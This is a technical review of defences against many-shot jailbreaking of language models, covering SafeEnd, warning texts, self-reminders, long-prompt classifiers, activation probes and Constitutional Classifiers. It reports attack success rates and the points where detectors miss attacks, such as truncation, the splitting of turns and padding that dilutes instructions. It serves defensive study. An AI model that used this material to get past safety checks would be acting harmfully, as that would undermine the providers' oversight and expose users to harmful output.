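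It is odd that one fixed example produced zeros in all sixteen results, particularly as 3.5% to 4.9% of the many-shot attacks still succeeded on every model. The pair may disrupt attacks that depend on a coherent conversation, or some responses may not have addressed the attacker's question. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, so an irrelevant response would count as a success for the defence. Reading a sample of the responses would show which explanation is right. The developers acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes and recommend broader human evaluation.

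As the number of harmful demonstrations increased from 32 to 256, Qwen's undefended rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, and Llama's peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. With SafeEnd, the rates stayed within about 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen across this range. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed within 2.1% and 2.5% with SafeEnd, compared with undefended rates of 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 demonstrations.

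An eightfold increase in demonstrations did not noticeably weaken SafeEnd, which may be its most important result, because a defence that only raised the intercept should weaken as the attack grows. However, showing whether the exponent fell would require log-probabilities, and the longest prompts were far from filling a modern context window.

The figures for this test conflict with the main results, which the developers label as coming from 32 demonstrations. In the longer test, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and Qwen reaches 39.5% only at the end of a rising series, so Qwen's figure at 32 demonstrations should be 22.0%. The main results most likely give each model's worst rate over the whole range, because the SafeEnd figures of 4.2% and 3.5% are also the upper limits in the longer test. The developers also report that SafeEnd reduced Llama's mean rate over eight combinations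 of attack and benchmark to 2.8%, but the eight figures they list average 2.3%. Neither problem changes the overall findings, but both make the exact numbers less reliable.

The wording of the examples may also have helped SafeEnd. To reduce noise, the developers made every question in the harmful demonstrations start with "How can I", and SafeEnd's example starts the same way. Chen and colleagues found that refusals resembling the attack work much better than general ones, so SafeEnd might be less effective against demonstrations with a different format. However, the results on Crescendo and X-Teaming, if reliable, suggest that it doesn't need a close match.

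### The fine-tuning result behind SafeEnd

SafeEnd's refusal example comes from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), in which Zhang, He and colleagues studied how to repair models that had lost their safety training through further fine-tuning. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested the mixture theory.) They fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which made the models answer nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned each model with ten passes over a single refusal. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage.

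| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Adding a single refusal example after the question worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100. It brought Mistral's and Qwen's rates of harmful responses slightly below their original levels, but didn't make either model safe in absolute terms.

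Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation method to choose the refusal from 256 candidates. General refusals worked better than specific ones. On a damaged Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, an example refusing a vague question about security checks lowered the rate to 0.0%, while one refusing a question about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. This is presumably why SafeEnd uses a vague example.

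They explain the repair by examining gradients. An example's gradient shows how to change each weight to make the model more likely to produce that example's answer. The refusal gradients were concentrated in a few directions, with the 20 strongest accounting for 86% to 95% of the gradient's energy (its squared size) in four models. The directions from one general refusal also overlapped heavily with those from the whole set of refusals (0.75 to 0.94 out of 1). So a single refusal teaches the model much the same thing as many refusals.

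Zhang and colleagues also claim that these directions are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. SafeEnd depends heavily on this claim. Their analysis measures how concentrated the refusal gradients are and how much they overlap, but does not report the angle between refusal and harmful gradients. The success of the repair is only indirect evidence for the claim.

Developers can also adjust the strength of fine-tuning, but nobody can set how strongly a model responds to an example in its prompt. When the researchers added the refusal's main gradient directions to the weights, the best strength was roughly 1.0 to 1.2 times the standard amount. Below about 0.8, many attacks still succeeded, and above 1.2 the model began refusing harmless requests.

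### In-context learning as hidden fine-tuning

SafeEnd's developers argue that the same kind of repair happens when a model merely reads a refusal. Their argument has four steps:

1. Harmful demonstrations move the model's internal representation of a harmful question away from the region associated with refusal.
2. Reading these demonstrations has the same effect as fine-tuning on them, with each one acting as a gradient step.
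3. To a first approximation, the movement is the average of the effects of those steps.
4. A refusal demonstration acts as a large step in the opposite direction and restores the refusal.

The developers measured the first step directly. A model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token at each layer. As the developers increased the number of harmful demonstrations before the same harmful question from 1 to 16, the question's hidden state moved steadily further from the refusal region.

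This is useful evidence that the attack gradually changes how the model represents the question. But we would also expect this drift under the mixture theory, in which examples shift weight from a safe distribution to a harmful one, so it doesn't favour the fine-tuning account. It also doesn't prove that the drift causes compliance. The measurements end at 16 demonstrations, while the tests of the defence start at 32.

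The second step relies on theoretical work about transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context can be rewritten as a change to the model's weights. In a transformer layer, the attention heads pass their output to a small neural network, whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for a token without the context, and let δ be the amount by which the context changes that output. The model then computes W(a + δ). Now change the weights by

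ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and leave out the context. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa + Wδ, which is exactly what the model computed with the context. Dherin and colleagues confirmed this numerically in a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

The theorem is weaker support for SafeEnd than it first appears. The change ΔW depends on the token the model is processing, so a context isn't equivalent to a single fixed set of new weights, which is what fine-tuning would produce. The changes can be written as gradient steps, but Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of weight changes can be, because one can define a loss function for each change whose gradient equals it. The gradient form therefore doesn't show that the model learns from its examples as it would through fine-tuning.

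Better evidence for that comes from their experiments, in which a transformer learned linear relationships from examples in its context. The implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to more positions, more layers and a more realistic network design, tested it on simple regression tasks, and left large models for later work. These tasks are very different from a chat model deciding whether to refuse a request.

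### The first-order formula

The third step turns the idea into a formula. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, derived a nearly identical one for a different purpose. They wanted to steer a model's activations as though somebody had fine-tuned it on a few examples. Let Z(x) be the hidden state for a question x, and let gᵢ be the gradient for example i. One step of fine-tuning on N examples changes the weights by −(η/N) Σ gᵢ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If J(x) describes how the hidden state responds to small changes in the weights, the hidden state moves by approximately:

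ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ J(x)gᵢ

The approximation ignores terms in η² and higher, so it works only for small steps. Sharma and Trivedi compute the gradients, use the approximation to calculate what a gradient step would do, and add the resulting shift to the activations. SafeEnd's developers use the formula to describe what happens when a model reads a prompt, although the model computes no gradients then. They acknowledge that this is an approximation and that it leaves out details of the architecture, text generation and safety training.

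Even as an approximation, the averaged formula fits the results poorly. If every harmful demonstration pushes the hidden state by one unit in the same direction, the average push is one unit whether there are 16 demonstrations or 256, so the formula does not explain why the drift would grow. The drift could grow if the learning rate increased with the number of examples, or if each example made its own step and the steps added up. The developers describe a separate step for each demonstration, which suggests the second explanation.

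The fourth step, the large opposing push, is also a problem, whether the formula averages the pushes or adds them. To cancel 32 harmful demonstrations of one unit each, the refusal has to push 32 units in the opposite direction, and to cancel 256 it has to push 256 units. If its strength stayed at 32, the combined push after 256 harmful demonstrations would still be 224 of the original 256 units, and the attack should recover. SafeEnd showed no sign of such recovery, so under this account the refusal would have to grow stronger as the attack grew longer.

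It could do so if the size of a push depends on how surprising an example is. In ordinary training, the error signal for a token is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave it. To use invented numbers, if a safe model gives the refusal a probability of 90%, the error signal is 0.1. If a long run of compliant answers lowers that probability to 5%, the signal rises to 0.95, nearly ten times as large. Each new compliant answer, however, is less surprising than the last and pushes the model less. Dherin and colleagues observed something similar in their regression tasks, where each added token changed the implicit weights less as the context grew.

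The first-order formula can't include this effect, because it calculates every gradient from the model's original weights. A safe model already gives refusals high probability, so under the formula the refusal should make a small step and the harmful demonstrations should make large ones. Explaining how one refusal could outweigh dozens of harmful examples therefore requires a different theory. SafeEnd's results show that the refusal has a large effect, but not that it works through anything like a gradient step.

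### What the position experiment shows

The developers also tried the same refusal in three positions on Llama-3.1-8B: at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and after the question. The second and third columns give results for the many-shot attack on HarmBench, and the last gives Crescendo's success rate on the same benchmark.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot success rate | Odds of success divided by | Crescendo success rate |
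|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | n/a | 77.0% |
| Start | 58.0% | 1.3 | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 2.4 | 55.8% |
| End | 4.2% | 40 | 0.0% |

One refusal at the start left the many-shot rate at 58.0%, and the In-Context Defense's ten refusals left it at 55.0%. The nine extra refusals therefore lowered the rate by three points, while moving a single refusal from the start to the end lowered it by about 54 points. The AdvBench results followed the same pattern.

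The importance of position supports the developers' design, as they claim, but not the formula behind it. The formula takes an average, which is the same in any order, so it predicts that the refusal should work equally well in all three positions. A version in which more surprising examples make larger steps would better explain the effect of position, since a refusal is more surprising after a run of compliant answers than before it.

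That version still can't explain how a refusal at the end would reverse the drift. Models such as Llama compute each token's hidden state only from that token and the ones before it, so text after the question can't change the question's own hidden states, which the harmful demonstrations have already shifted. A refusal at the start or in the middle could change them, but the defence was weak in those positions. At the end, it can only affect later computation, including the state from which the model begins its answer.

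Recency is a simpler explanation, since SafeEnd's refusal is the last thing the model reads. SafeEnd's results do not fully match the bias Dai and Patel measured, because its refusal worked noticeably better in the middle than at the start, while Dai and Patel's harmful examples were about equally weak in both positions. But the two experiments differ in several ways, and a general bias towards recent text would produce the broad pattern in both.

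Copying may also contribute. With SafeEnd, the most recent answer in the prompt is an apology followed by a refusal, so the model may produce another. This would explain why one example can outweigh 256, since only the latest answer would matter much. But the model must copy selectively, or it would also refuse harmless questions. It may detect that the attacker's question is harmful even without SafeEnd, and need only a recent example of how to respond.

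Three further tests would help separate these explanations. The first would put the refusal after the last harmful demonstration but before the question. The recency and surprise explanations both predict that it would still work well there. If it didn't, the defence would depend on the refusal coming between the question and the answer. The second would replace the refusal at the end with a harmless question and answer. If this also stopped the attack, interrupting the attacker's pattern would matter more than the refusal. The third would replace the refusal example with a plain instruction to refuse harmful requests, to show whether the model needs an example. The developers don't report results for any of these tests.

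A search found no independent replication of SafeEnd. One research team tested it on models from 2024 and 2025, using one automated judge, and left attackers who know about the defence to future work. The finding that position matters looks the most reliable, because the differences are large, appear on both benchmarks and agree with Dai and Patel's findings on order. The claim that a single refusal stops nearly all many-shot attacks needs confirmation from another group, preferably one that states the full prompt layout.

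## Warning text placed around the prompt

In the Cautionary Warning Defense, which Anil and colleagues published two years before SafeEnd, the provider puts a warning before the user's prompt and a one-line reminder after it, and shows the model no refusals. Against the longest attack in the comparison, this lowered the success rate from 61% to 2%, while twenty refusal examples lowered it only to 54%. SafeEnd's developers did not report what happens when a plain instruction replaces the refusal example after the question, but this defense comes close to that test.

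### The two texts

The opening warning is a paragraph of about 60 words. It tells the model that the upcoming question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its core values. It asks the model to reflect before answering and permits it to refuse. It also says that the question may be harmless, so the model should consider the intent behind it.

The closing reminder is a single line of eleven words in brackets. It tells the model to reply only if doing so doesn't conflict with its principles.

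Write w₁ for the opening warning and w₂ for the closing reminder. When a many-shot prompt arrives, the model reads:

w₁ q₁ a₁ q₂ a₂ … qₙ aₙ Q w₂

The provider's software adds the same two texts to every prompt. The closing reminder goes at the end of the user's message, just before the model's turn, so there is no uncertainty about the layout as there is with SafeEnd. The method needs no access to the weights and adds only about 70 words to each request.

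The wording gives the model a reason to refuse but doesn't order it to. The sentence about harmless questions is presumably meant to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

### The comparison on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues describe the experiment in Appendix I. They took 256 harmful questions from all the categories of their misuse dataset, which covers violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods and services such as drugs and gambling. They built many-shot prompts with between 8 and 205 harmful demonstrations and tested Claude 2.0 with no defence, with the In-Context Defense and with the Cautionary Warning Defense. They judged the answers with the same prompted classifier that they used to recognise refusals elsewhere in the paper.

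The In-Context Defense used 20 other harmful questions, each paired with a refusal from Claude 2.0 that was checked by hand. The same 20 pairs came before every prompt, however long the attack was. The table gives the results at 205 shots.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | n/a |
| 20 refusal examples before the prompt | 54% | 1.3 |
| Warning before, reminder after | 2% | 77 |

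At every length, the refusal examples reduced the success rate slightly and the warnings kept it low.

The paper is slightly unclear about which questions these percentages cover. Anil and colleagues attach them to the deception category in the main text but to questions from every category in the appendix, where the chart's caption doesn't mention a category. If the percentages cover all 256 questions, 2% is about five answers, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. If they cover only deception, and the four categories were equally large, 2% is one answer out of 64, and the true rate could be as high as 8%. On either reading, the fall from 61% is too large to be explained by chance.

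The fall from 61% to 54% is about 18 answers out of 256, which could be due to chance. But the refusal examples helped a little at every length, so they probably had a small real effect.

The refusal result also helps to settle how the effects of refusals add up. If the effect of examples grows with the logarithm of their number, and a refusal is as strong as a harmful demonstration, then 20 refusals would make 205 harmful demonstrations about as weak as nine. Nine should have very little effect on Claude 2.0, since five had none, yet the defended attack still succeeded 54% of the time. The result fits much better if each refusal cancels one harmful demonstration, which leaves the attacker with 185. Refusals at the start of the prompt may also count for less than the harmful demonstrations that follow them.

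Anil and colleagues considered adding more refusals as the attack grows, but rejected the idea as impractical because the provider would have to adjust the defence to the scale of each attack.

Anil and colleagues always used the two warning texts together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They tested only one model and only the plain many-shot attack, not its stronger combinations with other jailbreaks. They also did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary users. They wanted to find out first whether any change to the prompt could stop the attack, and they left the trade-off with usefulness to future work.

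### A misreading of the 2% figure

Anthropic wrote in its web post about the research that it had more success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model receives it. It said one such technique lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Press coverage encouraged the natural conclusion that a classifier caught the attacks. *LLM Guardrails Fall to a Simple "Many-Shot Jailbreaking" Attack, Anthropic Warns*, an article on the technology site Hackster, linked the fall in attack success to the classification and modification of prompts and described these measures as already running in Claude. Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* repeated the classification wording with the same two figures, then described the Cautionary Warning Defense by name.

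The experiment adds the same two texts to every prompt, whether or not it looks like an attack. The only classifier runs afterwards, on Claude's answers, to detect whether the attack worked.

Anthropic may have had a two-stage system in mind. In the same post, it compares its methods to how it handles questions about elections, where it identifies the relevant prompts and offers extra context. For many-shot attacks, a classifier could flag suspicious prompts and the software could add the warnings only to those. But Anthropic published no results for such a system. It also didn't specify in the post which mitigations it had deployed, and said it was still studying how these methods affect the usefulness of its models.

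A two-stage system, which adds warnings only to prompts that a classifier flags, would perform differently from one that adds them to every prompt. If the classifier flagged 90% of many-shot prompts (an invented figure), the attack would succeed 2% of the time on those and 61% of the time on the rest, or 7.9% overall. Most ordinary users would be spared the warnings, but every attack that the classifier missed would reach an undefended model. The 2% figure is therefore evidence for adding warnings to every prompt, not for using classifiers.

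### Self-reminders and goal prioritisation

In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Anil and colleagues call the Cautionary Warning Defense closely related to self-reminders, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023. With self-reminders, the provider adds text before and after the user's request that tells the model to behave as a responsible assistant. The two methods have almost the same layout. The main difference is that the opening warning in the Cautionary Warning Defense also alerts the model to a possible trick.

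Goal prioritisation, also from 2023, is based on the idea that jailbreaks work by creating a conflict between the model's goals of being helpful and being safe. The provider adds an instruction to put safety first whenever the two conflict. This applies most directly to jailbreaks that explicitly demand a cooperative answer. A many-shot prompt instead pushes the model towards compliance through the pattern of earlier answers, so an instruction about priorities has to counteract that pattern indirectly.

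Self-reminders and goal prioritisation both predate the work on attacks with hundreds of demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues compared their warning only with refusal examples. Results for the two methods against other jailbreaks therefore can't show whether either would match the 2%. Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of defence, role and task instructions in system prompts, also without harmful demonstrations.

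### Why a warning might work where examples fail

Anil and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two defences. One possibility is that an example's influence depends on how many other examples are in the prompt, while an instruction's doesn't. In the toy model from their appendix, an attention head averages over all the shots in the prompt. With 20 refusals and 205 harmful demonstrations, the refusals make up 9% of that average, and the attacker can shrink this share by adding harmful shots. A warning isn't a shot, so it would not enter the average in the same way.

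However, the toy model can't be the whole explanation. The head's attention to the very start of the text also shrinks as the number of shots grows, so if the opening warning merely competed for attention, longer prompts would weaken it too.

A better reason may be that a warning changes what the model infers from the demonstrations. A model that reads 20 refusals followed by 205 compliant answers sees an assistant that mostly complies, and the refusals don't explain why. With a warning, the model can read the 205 answers as part of a trick. In the mixture theory, each harmful demonstration shifts the log-odds of compliance by u. Refusals subtract a separate amount and leave u unchanged, whereas a warning that makes the model discount the demonstrations would lower u, so the attack would gain less from each added shot.

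This explanation is speculative, but it matches chat model training in that developers fine-tune the models to follow instructions, including instructions about how to treat other text. No comparable training teaches a model that a few early refusals should outweigh a long run of later answers.

The position of the added text may matter as much as its content. The closing reminder comes right before the model's answer, while the 20 refusal examples were placed as far from the answer as possible. Given SafeEnd's results, those refusals might have worked much better after the question.

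The closing reminder also interrupts the attacker's pattern by putting a sentence in a different voice between the final question and the answer. Almost any sentence there might weaken the attack a little.

The wording may work better on Claude than on other companies' models, because both texts appeal to the model's values or principles and Anthropic trains its models on written principles.

A simple experiment could separate most of these possibilities by comparing five versions of each prompt: no added text, only the opening warning, only the closing reminder, both, and a neutral sentence in place of the closing reminder. If the neutral sentence worked nearly as well as the reminder, the interruption would explain most of the effect. If the opening warning worked well alone, position would matter less than the SafeEnd results suggest.

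### Whether the warning survives longer prompts

Anil and colleagues stopped at 205 shots in this comparison and reported only attack success rates. Without log-probabilities, we can't tell whether the warning lowers the exponent of the power law, and the attack could be slowly getting stronger even while its success rate stays near 2%.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Going from 61% to 2% lowers the log-odds by 4.3. Suppose the warning always lowers them by this amount, and each doubling of the demonstrations raises them by 2 (an invented figure). The attacker would then need about 900 demonstrations to get back to 61%, or about 4,200 if each doubling raises the log-odds by only 1. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 270 per demonstration if they held 256 demonstrations. At that rate, 900 demonstrations would take about 250,000 tokens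 and 4,200 would take about 1.1 million. Some models could already accept a million tokens in 2024. If the warning instead makes the model discount each demonstration, as suggested above, the attacker would need many more.

No published test of the warning covers prompts that long, but two 2026 studies, neither of which used harmful demonstrations, measured how well other added instructions work as the surrounding text grows.

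In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) mainly studied small add-on modules that push a model towards a set of written principles. For comparison, they also tested two plain system instructions, one telling the model to avoid misuse and the other summarising the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. On short prompts, both instructions worked well against four fixed jailbreaks on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The table gives attack success rates, calculated from the changes they report.

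| Jailbreak | No instruction | Misuse instruction | Constitution instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request reworded as a question about the past | 35.2% | 11.5% | 24.4% |
| Request placed inside a coding task | 24.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Request nested in a harmless-looking task | 23.6% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Templates that try to reverse refusals | 56.0% | 35.5% | 12.8% |

Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that the instructions worked because they were so close to the attack. To test this, they inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book, *The Horse in History*, between the instruction and the refusal-reversing templates. The instructions protected the model less as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse with an instruction than with the same padding and no instruction.

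The undefended model's attack success rate fell from 55.2% with no padding to 47.5% with 8,192 tokens, then rose to 54.1% with 32,768 and 64.1% with 65,536. Modules that acted at every token position kept working at every padding length. This supports Lowet and Kurzeja's explanation that a model pays less attention to a system instruction as the text after it grows, but it doesn't explain why an instruction would end up doing harm.

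The instructions also barely helped in longer conversations. Crescendo, which escalates gradually over many turns, succeeded 99.2% of the time against the undefended model and about 96% of the time with the misuse instruction. The growing distance from the instruction may be part of the reason, but the attacker also adapts to the model's replies, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

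These findings apply most directly to the opening warning. At 205 shots, it would have stood about 56,000 tokens from the final question, close to the longest padding in the Qwen experiment. If Claude 2.0 behaved like Qwen, the opening warning contributed little at that length and the closing reminder provided most of the protection. That is a big assumption, because Qwen3.5-4B is far smaller than a leading commercial model, and three of every four of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. Such a model may lose track of a distant instruction more easily. The padding was also harmless prose, while the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt keep reminding the model of the behaviour that the warning describes.

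*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) studied prompt injection, a different attack in which the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for the user. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful, so refusal training plays a much smaller part. In both attacks, a short piece of trusted text has to prevail over a much longer stretch that contains the attacker's text.

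Phan and colleagues tested 694 questions with both a short passage and one of about 4,000 words, averaging the results over five ways of writing the injection. With a reminder before the passage not to follow instructions in the data, 43.1% of attacks succeeded on short passages and 81.4% on long ones. With a prompt that warned the model about malicious content, the rates were 51.1% and 80.4%. Phan and colleagues conclude that longer text dilutes such prompts.

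These figures appear to come from Llama-3.1-70B. If so, both prompts were slightly worse than no defence on long passages, where the undefended model's rate was 75.5%. This resembles the result on Qwen, but with far less text.

Phan and colleagues also tested a "sandwich" prompt, which repeats the user's request after the passage. It became slightly more effective as the passages grew.

| Model | No defence, short → long | Sandwich, short → long |
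|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% → 87.4% | 61.6% → 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% → 75.5% | 29.4% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% → 73.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

The sandwich prompt was still far from a complete defence. On Llama-3.1-70B, an injection that used natural changes of topic succeeded 79.7% of the time with short passages and 69.2% with long ones. However, the prompt was less effective with longer passages against an attack that Phan and colleagues designed to get past their own filter.

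Text at the front can also fail for reasons other than length. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues hid instructions in the short results that an AI agent received from its tools. The reminder at the front lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B only from 96.5% to 92.6%. The sandwich prompt lowered it to 12.0% but left more than a fifth of the agent's runs unusable.

Like the sandwich prompt, the closing reminder in the Cautionary Warning Defense comes at the end of the prompt, so it stays next to the model's answer however many demonstrations the attacker adds. This makes it the more promising of the defense's two texts for long prompts. But the sandwich prompt also repeats the user's task, which gives the model something specific to return to. In a many-shot prompt, the user's task is the harmful question, so repeating it would help the attacker. The closing reminder has to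 rely on general principles instead.

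## Classifiers that flag a many-shot prompt

The Cautionary Warning Defense adds its text to every prompt, including harmless ones. A provider could instead use a classifier, a program that scores text, to identify likely many-shot attacks and act only on those. The provider flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary prompts. Researchers built the best-documented classifiers for other attacks or for jailbreaks in general, so most of the evidence on many-shot prompts is indirect.

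### What a detector can look for

A many-shot prompt contains dozens or hundreds of question-answer pairs, usually under labels that imitate role markers. Software can count these pairs without any machine learning. But a customer who pastes in fifty labelled complaints, or someone who wants a summary of a long chat transcript, sends a prompt with much the same structure.

The content of the examples is better evidence of a many-shot attack. A 128-shot prompt gives a general harm classifier 128 examples in which to detect harmful content. Few ordinary prompts contain even a dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs, although safety researchers and content moderators do send some that do.

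The final question can also help identify an attack. In a plain many-shot attack, it can be an openly harmful request, because the demonstrations get the model past its refusal. The provider could extract the question and give it to the model alone, and a safety-trained model would usually refuse it. But finding where the question begins is hard because the attacker wrote the text.

Unusual text statistics are much less useful. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity filter is good at catching optimised suffixes, which look like random characters. The fluent dialogue that Anil and colleagues used doesn't have unusually high perplexity. Under the power law, each harmful answer also becomes easier to predict as more demonstrations precede it, so the average perplexity should fall as the attack grows. This may be another reason why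 the filter barely lowered many-shot success rates in the SafeEnd tests. Flagging unusually predictable text wouldn't help much either, because the filter would flag any long list of similar examples.

A provider can also check the model's internal activations or its answer. Checking the answer has a big advantage here because it is usually short, however long the prompt is, and the attack fails unless the answer contains harmful material.

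### Fitting a long prompt into a classifier

A 205-shot prompt of the kind Anil and colleagues tested has about 56,000 tokens. A standard transformer classifier compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, calculate that a 6,144-token conversation requires about 38 million pairwise comparisons per layer. A 56,000-token prompt would require about 3.1 billion.

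The remedy that takes the least compute is truncation, which keeps a fixed number of tokens and discards the rest. Keeping the end of a many-shot prompt is probably enough, because the classifier's input then includes the question and the last few demonstrations. If truncation keeps the beginning instead, the input includes some demonstrations but leaves out the question.

Splitting a prompt into segments that fit the classifier keeps all of the text. The classifier scores each segment, and software pools the scores into a single verdict. A common pooling rule flags the whole prompt if any segment's score crosses the threshold. This suits an attack confined to one part of the prompt, but false alarms become more likely as the number of segments grows. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary segments and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm on an ordinary prompt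 with k segments is 1 − 0.99^k. At 512 tokens per segment, a 56,000-token prompt has about 110 segments, and the chance is 67%.

Averaging the scores, or counting the flagged segments, should work better against many-shot attacks because nearly every segment contains harmful material. If the same classifier caught only 70% of harmful segments, it would still flag about 77 of the 110 segments in a many-shot prompt and about one in an ordinary prompt, so a threshold of 20 or 30 would separate them easily. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes cluster, as when a crime novel might trigger the classifier on page after page.

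Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler train the pooling step instead of using a fixed rule. Their detector encodes each turn of a conversation separately, up to 256 tokens per turn. A small transformer then compares the summaries of the turns and can refer back to individual words in any turn. They trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on another 14,038, including 5,856 jailbreaks. The table compares the detector with some of their baselines.

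| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, turns averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison favours the trained detector because Hu and colleagues generated about 55% of the test jailbreaks themselves, and these belong to types that also appear in the training data. Averaging probably did badly because the harmful material in many of the attacks appears in only a few turns, so the gap might be smaller on many-shot prompts.

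None of the test sources consists of many-shot prompts, and the average conversation had fewer than 2,000 tokens. The detector's performance on a many-shot attack would also depend on how the attacker divides it into turns. The detector keeps only the 24 most recent turns. If each question and answer were a separate turn, it would process the final question and about a dozen demonstrations, which might well be enough to detect the attack. But Anil and colleagues put the whole dialogue inside one user message, which the detector would treat as a single turn and cut to 256 tokens, or roughly one demonstration.

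The most useful recent figures for inputs as long as a many-shot prompt come from research on prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on academic papers, résumés, email threads and code changes, with 100 synthetic documents of each kind. The documents ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and the planted text impersonated someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. Two detectors flagged every document, with or without an attack, and two flagged none. The table gives the range for the other five across the four kinds of document.

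| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 41–95% | 0–5% |

The pattern was the same for real documents. Liu and colleagues also tried splitting the inputs and flagging a document if any segment triggered the detector. Smaller segments led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic above, and no segment size balanced the two well.

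These miss rates are a poor guide to how often detectors would miss many-shot attacks. A many-shot prompt consists almost entirely of the attacker's text, which should make it easier to detect than a prompt injection, a short passage in a long harmless document. The false alarms are more relevant because they show how detectors behave on long ordinary documents.

### Reading the model's activations

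A model already computes activations for every token of a prompt, so a detector that uses them doesn't have to process the text again. SafeEnd measured a steady drift in hidden states, which is some reason to expect a signal from many-shot prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for such signals in eight open models. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way array of prompts, token positions and hidden dimensions, then used tensor decomposition to approximate the array as a sum of 20 simple components. A simple classifier separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts using 20 numbers per prompt, which show how strongly each component is present. The classifiers worked well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

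The researchers then used the classifier during generation. When it rated a layer's activations more than 70% likely to come from a jailbreak, the software skipped that layer. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its refusal behaviour, so that the model's own safety training could not account for the results. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and disrupted 8.

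Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a successful defence, and they don't report how many of the 100 attacks worked without the intervention, so the true improvement could be smaller than 78 attacks. Their data consisted mainly of jailbreaks that give instructions, such as orders to play a character with no morals, and they describe no many-shot prompts. Most of the 22 attacks that succeeded repeated their instructions throughout the prompt. The defence may therefore also do poorly against many-shot attacks, which rely on repeating examples.

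### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly tested classifiers come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used language models to generate synthetic training examples from the list, then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They fine-tuned two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the prompt, while the output classifier scores the answer after each token and stops it as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

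Paid outsiders spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying to get an early version to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

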